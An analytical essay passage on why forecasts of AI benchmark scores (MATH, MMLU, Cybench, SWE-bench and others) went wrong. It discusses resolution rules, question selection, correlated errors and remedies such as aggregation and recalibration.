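Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasting question about MATH resolved. If it had published a day later, the record would apparently still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7%, the best-known example of forecasters underestimating AI, would have been 5.8 points too high. Forecasters would still have been wrong about the pace of progress, but this would have shown only in the next year's result.

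The error on MATH in 2023 also depended on a rule, which excluded a method that scored about 10 points above the 69.6% record. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's error would have been about +7 instead of −3.4, making the forecast too pessimistic rather than slightly too optimistic.

Commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether to count scores that models achieve by running code. One side argued that a script can try a thousand possible answers to a contest problem, so the test would measure programming instead of problem-solving. The people whose scores serve as MATH's human baseline worked without calculators, as did contestants in the competitions that supplied many of the problems. The other side replied that code runs on the same kind of hardware as the model, and that a model might in principle contain its own calculator. The choice matters because GPT-4's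 score with code was almost 15 points above the June 2023 record. Either rule is reasonable, but forecasters need to know which applies before they answer.

Sometimes the organisation being assessed changes the measure that a forecast depends on. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would rate a model's risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "High" by the end of 2025, and the median respondent gave this a 30% chance. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later review lists it as having resolved "yes". The forecast was poor under that resolution, but it would have been left out of the forecasters' record if the organisers had dropped the question.

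Specifying the version of a benchmark in advance prevents some of these disputes. For instance, the survey's Cybench question covered the 40 tasks published in August 2024, even if the benchmark's designers later replaced some of them.

### Which benchmarks become forecasting questions

Question writers prefer benchmarks with a public record and automatic scoring because forecasts about them are easy to settle, so the tests that people forecast are not a random sample of what AI systems do. Developers can also easily measure their progress on such tasks, so scores may rise faster there than in work that is harder to grade. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, with clear feedback and little going on in parallel.

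A survey's questions also reflect the interests of the people running it. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like the worldview behind *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development. Asking about coding and machine learning makes sense for that purpose, but it leaves out many fields where progress may have been slower.

This kind of selection doesn't automatically make forecasts too low. If everyone knows that a benchmark is popular with developers, forecasters can take that into account, as respondents did on SWE-bench Verified. But the selection does limit what we can learn from the errors about AI as a whole.

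A more serious problem arises when people choose which results to discuss after seeing them. Steinhardt's first contest had four benchmarks, and progress on one of them, CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack, was slower than forecast. His review the next year covered only the "most notable" two, MATH and MMLU, which had produced the biggest surprises. The persuasion tournament also included those two. They were natural choices because they test language models, but anyone who read only the later reviews would have missed the slow progress on CIFAR-10.

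### When one surprise causes many errors

A strong new model can set records on several benchmarks at once. GPT-4 set the MMLU record used to settle the June 2023 forecast, and OpenAI set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4. Steinhardt warned that his good results rested on only two forecasts. Because both records came from the same model, they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

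Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. If forecasters misjudge that shared ability, their errors will be correlated too, though correlated scores don't always lead to correlated errors.

If each pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

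$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With 12 errors and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 3.8. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, it gives 2.8 and 1.8. A dozen forecasts that all turned out too low may therefore be evidence of only two or three surprises. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much, because with a correlation of 0.3 the number can never exceed 3.3. Forecasts for more years would help more, as long as the surprises in different years are unrelated.

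The errors in the 2025 survey went in both directions, though, from +1.03 units of log-odds on Cybench to −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified, so a single misjudgement about AI progress can't explain them all. The average over the four benchmarks scored in percentages was +0.27, with a standard error of 0.34 even if we treat the errors as independent. That is too little evidence to say that respondents were biased in either direction. Prieto likewise found no obvious common cause behind the biggest surprises in the Metaculus tournament.

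### Remedies

In 2021, a forecaster who knew the history of earlier benchmarks could have given a result of 50% on MATH a small but real chance. On LAMBADA, which asks models for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. That gain of 2.5 units of log-odds is almost the same as the gain on MATH, which started from nearly the same score. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, models passed the human score in about a year and a half.

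However, such precedents are easy to find after a surprise. A proper base rate would have to count every new benchmark with a low starting score, including those on which nobody made progress. Even then, the base rate would be more useful for setting the width of the forecast than its median.

A practical way to widen a forecast is to mix it with a very broad one. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had put 90% of the probability on a narrow range around 12.7% and spread the other 10% evenly from 0% to 100%. The chance of a score of at least 50.3% would have been about 5% instead of almost zero. The median would hardly have moved, so mixing reduces overconfidence but doesn't correct the underestimate.

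The evidence is better for combining forecasts from many people. In the persuasion tournament, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians made forecasts much more accurate. Combining forecasts helps because mistakes that differ from person to person cancel out, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as failing to allow for a method like Minerva's.

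The benefit also levels off as the crowd grows. Questions in the Metaculus tournament had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto found no relation between the number of forecasters and the accuracy of the forecast. He suspects that even the smallest crowds were already large enough that adding people would not help much.

Aggregation is also popular with builders of forecasting bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in a tournament in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. This is weak evidence that aggregation helps, because we don't know how many of the losers did the same.

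The same review covers recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities according to past results. A common version, Platt scaling, replaces a probability p with a new one p′ by the rule

$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p).$$

A value of b below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 makes them more extreme. Recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Those gains are small compared with the score of 0.25 that someone gets by always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions. The tests covered general questions rather than benchmark scores.

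Correcting a forecast can mean making it more confident. On 23 yes-or-no questions from the earlier Metaculus series, Prieto's estimates suggest that the crowd wasn't confident enough and that b should have been about 2, which would turn a forecast of 70% into one of about 85%. The estimates were uncertain enough that the forecasts may have needed no correction. Carlini's readers, by contrast, gave intervals that were too narrow, so a correction learned from one kind of question may be wrong for another.

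Practice might help forecasters more directly. Steinhardt credits it for his wide range for the 2024 MATH score, a range he thought held up better than the experts'. He says most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. But he was explaining his own success, and he did so before the result was known. A fair test would be to train some forecasters and not others, then compare their intervals on the same benchmarks.
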